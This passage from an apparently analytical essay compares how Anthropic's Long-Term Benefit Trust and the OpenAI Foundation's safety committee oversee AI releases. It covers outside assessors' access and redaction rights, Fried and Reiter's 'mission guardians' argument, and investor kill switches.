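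A more general test is to compare the planned launch date of each major model, as staff understood it a month ahead, with the actual date. For every delay, we could then ask who wanted it and whether Altman had opposed it. If the committee had held up even one release for weeks when he wanted it to go ahead, that would be stronger evidence that it can stop him than any number of clauses saying it can.

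### Outside assessors and what they may publish

An oversight body learns most of what it knows from the people it oversees. Outside assessors could help, because they can look for themselves. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six people from METR access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

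In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can matter a lot even when the company can't change the conclusions. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's summary and can't tell whether the missing evidence would also have embarrassed the company. Assessors can reduce this problem by stating how much they had to leave out and whether it would make readers more or less worried. METR did something like this in an October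 review, where it said that examples withheld from the public made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

None of these assessors can stop a release, so their influence depends on someone with power reading their reports. They are most useful if they can go directly to the trustees or the safety committee without management's permission. A full report given to the committee a week before a launch would be more useful than a redacted one published a month after it.

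### Should guardians answer to investors?

Better information doesn't help if the people who receive it use their power badly. Fried and Reiter call the people who control these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals". They choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say such guardians will do too little, because investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission.

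The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. The decision hurt investors, as several American states sold their Unilever securities and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. It also led to the opposite of what the directors wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently.

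Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI's dismissal of Altman the second such failure. They expect Anthropic to avoid a third, partly because its stockholders can amend the trust, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The trustees know about this power, so they have a reason to be moderate even if the stockholders never use it.

This argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose missions conflict so sharply with investors' interests. The OpenAI case is also ambiguous, because the directors said they had lost trust in Altman, a reason any board might give. (Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.) Still, they make a good point about competence, that we shouldn't assume people will use power well just because they have no financial reason to use it badly.

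The case for insulating guardians from investors is that investors bear only part of the harm an AI company could cause. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company's directors need incentives to consider people far beyond it. Suppose a release would add $20 billion to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would destroy the company and cost everyone else $10 trillion. Investors favor the release because their expected loss is $10 billion, less than the $20 billion they would gain, even though everyone else's expected loss is $100 billion.

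Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the kill switch if humanity were in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. In the example, though, investors who cared only about money would want to use it against trustees who were right to object. Investors might also sincerely believe the risk was smaller than the trustees thought. They can use the switch against good guardians as well as reckless ones, and Fried and Reiter accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

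An oversight body could itself answer to someone who represents the public. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, partly does, because state attorneys general can intervene if it neglects its mission. Bracy reports that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, means or political influence to do the job well, but the attorneys general have already made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. At Anthropic, the company and some of its long-term stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, but the public has no comparable representative.

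### The two bodies compared

| Question | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| What may it decide? | Who fills four of seven board seats. **Unknown:** whether it has any vetoes since the IPO | Who fills every board seat, and whether to halt a release. **Unknown:** the full list of the committee's powers |
| What does it learn, and how early? | Advance notice of certain major transactions. **Unknown:** whether trustees see test results before a release | Nine of 11 Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. **Unknown:** what the committee sees before a release, and when |
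| Who chooses its members? | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The Foundation's existing directors, including Altman |
| What do they stand to gain or lose? | No equity, but one trustee became an Anthropic executive. **Unknown:** whether any rule limits such moves | The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, and some directors have stakes in its partners. **Unknown:** who steps aside from which decisions |
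| Who can abolish or outvote it? | A supermajority of stockholders. **Unknown:** how large, and whose votes count | Shareholders can remove a few directors, whom the Foundation can replace. The attorneys general can oppose changes to the structure |
| Has it ever said no? | **Unknown:** no well-known case | **Unknown:** no well-known case since the 2025 agreement |
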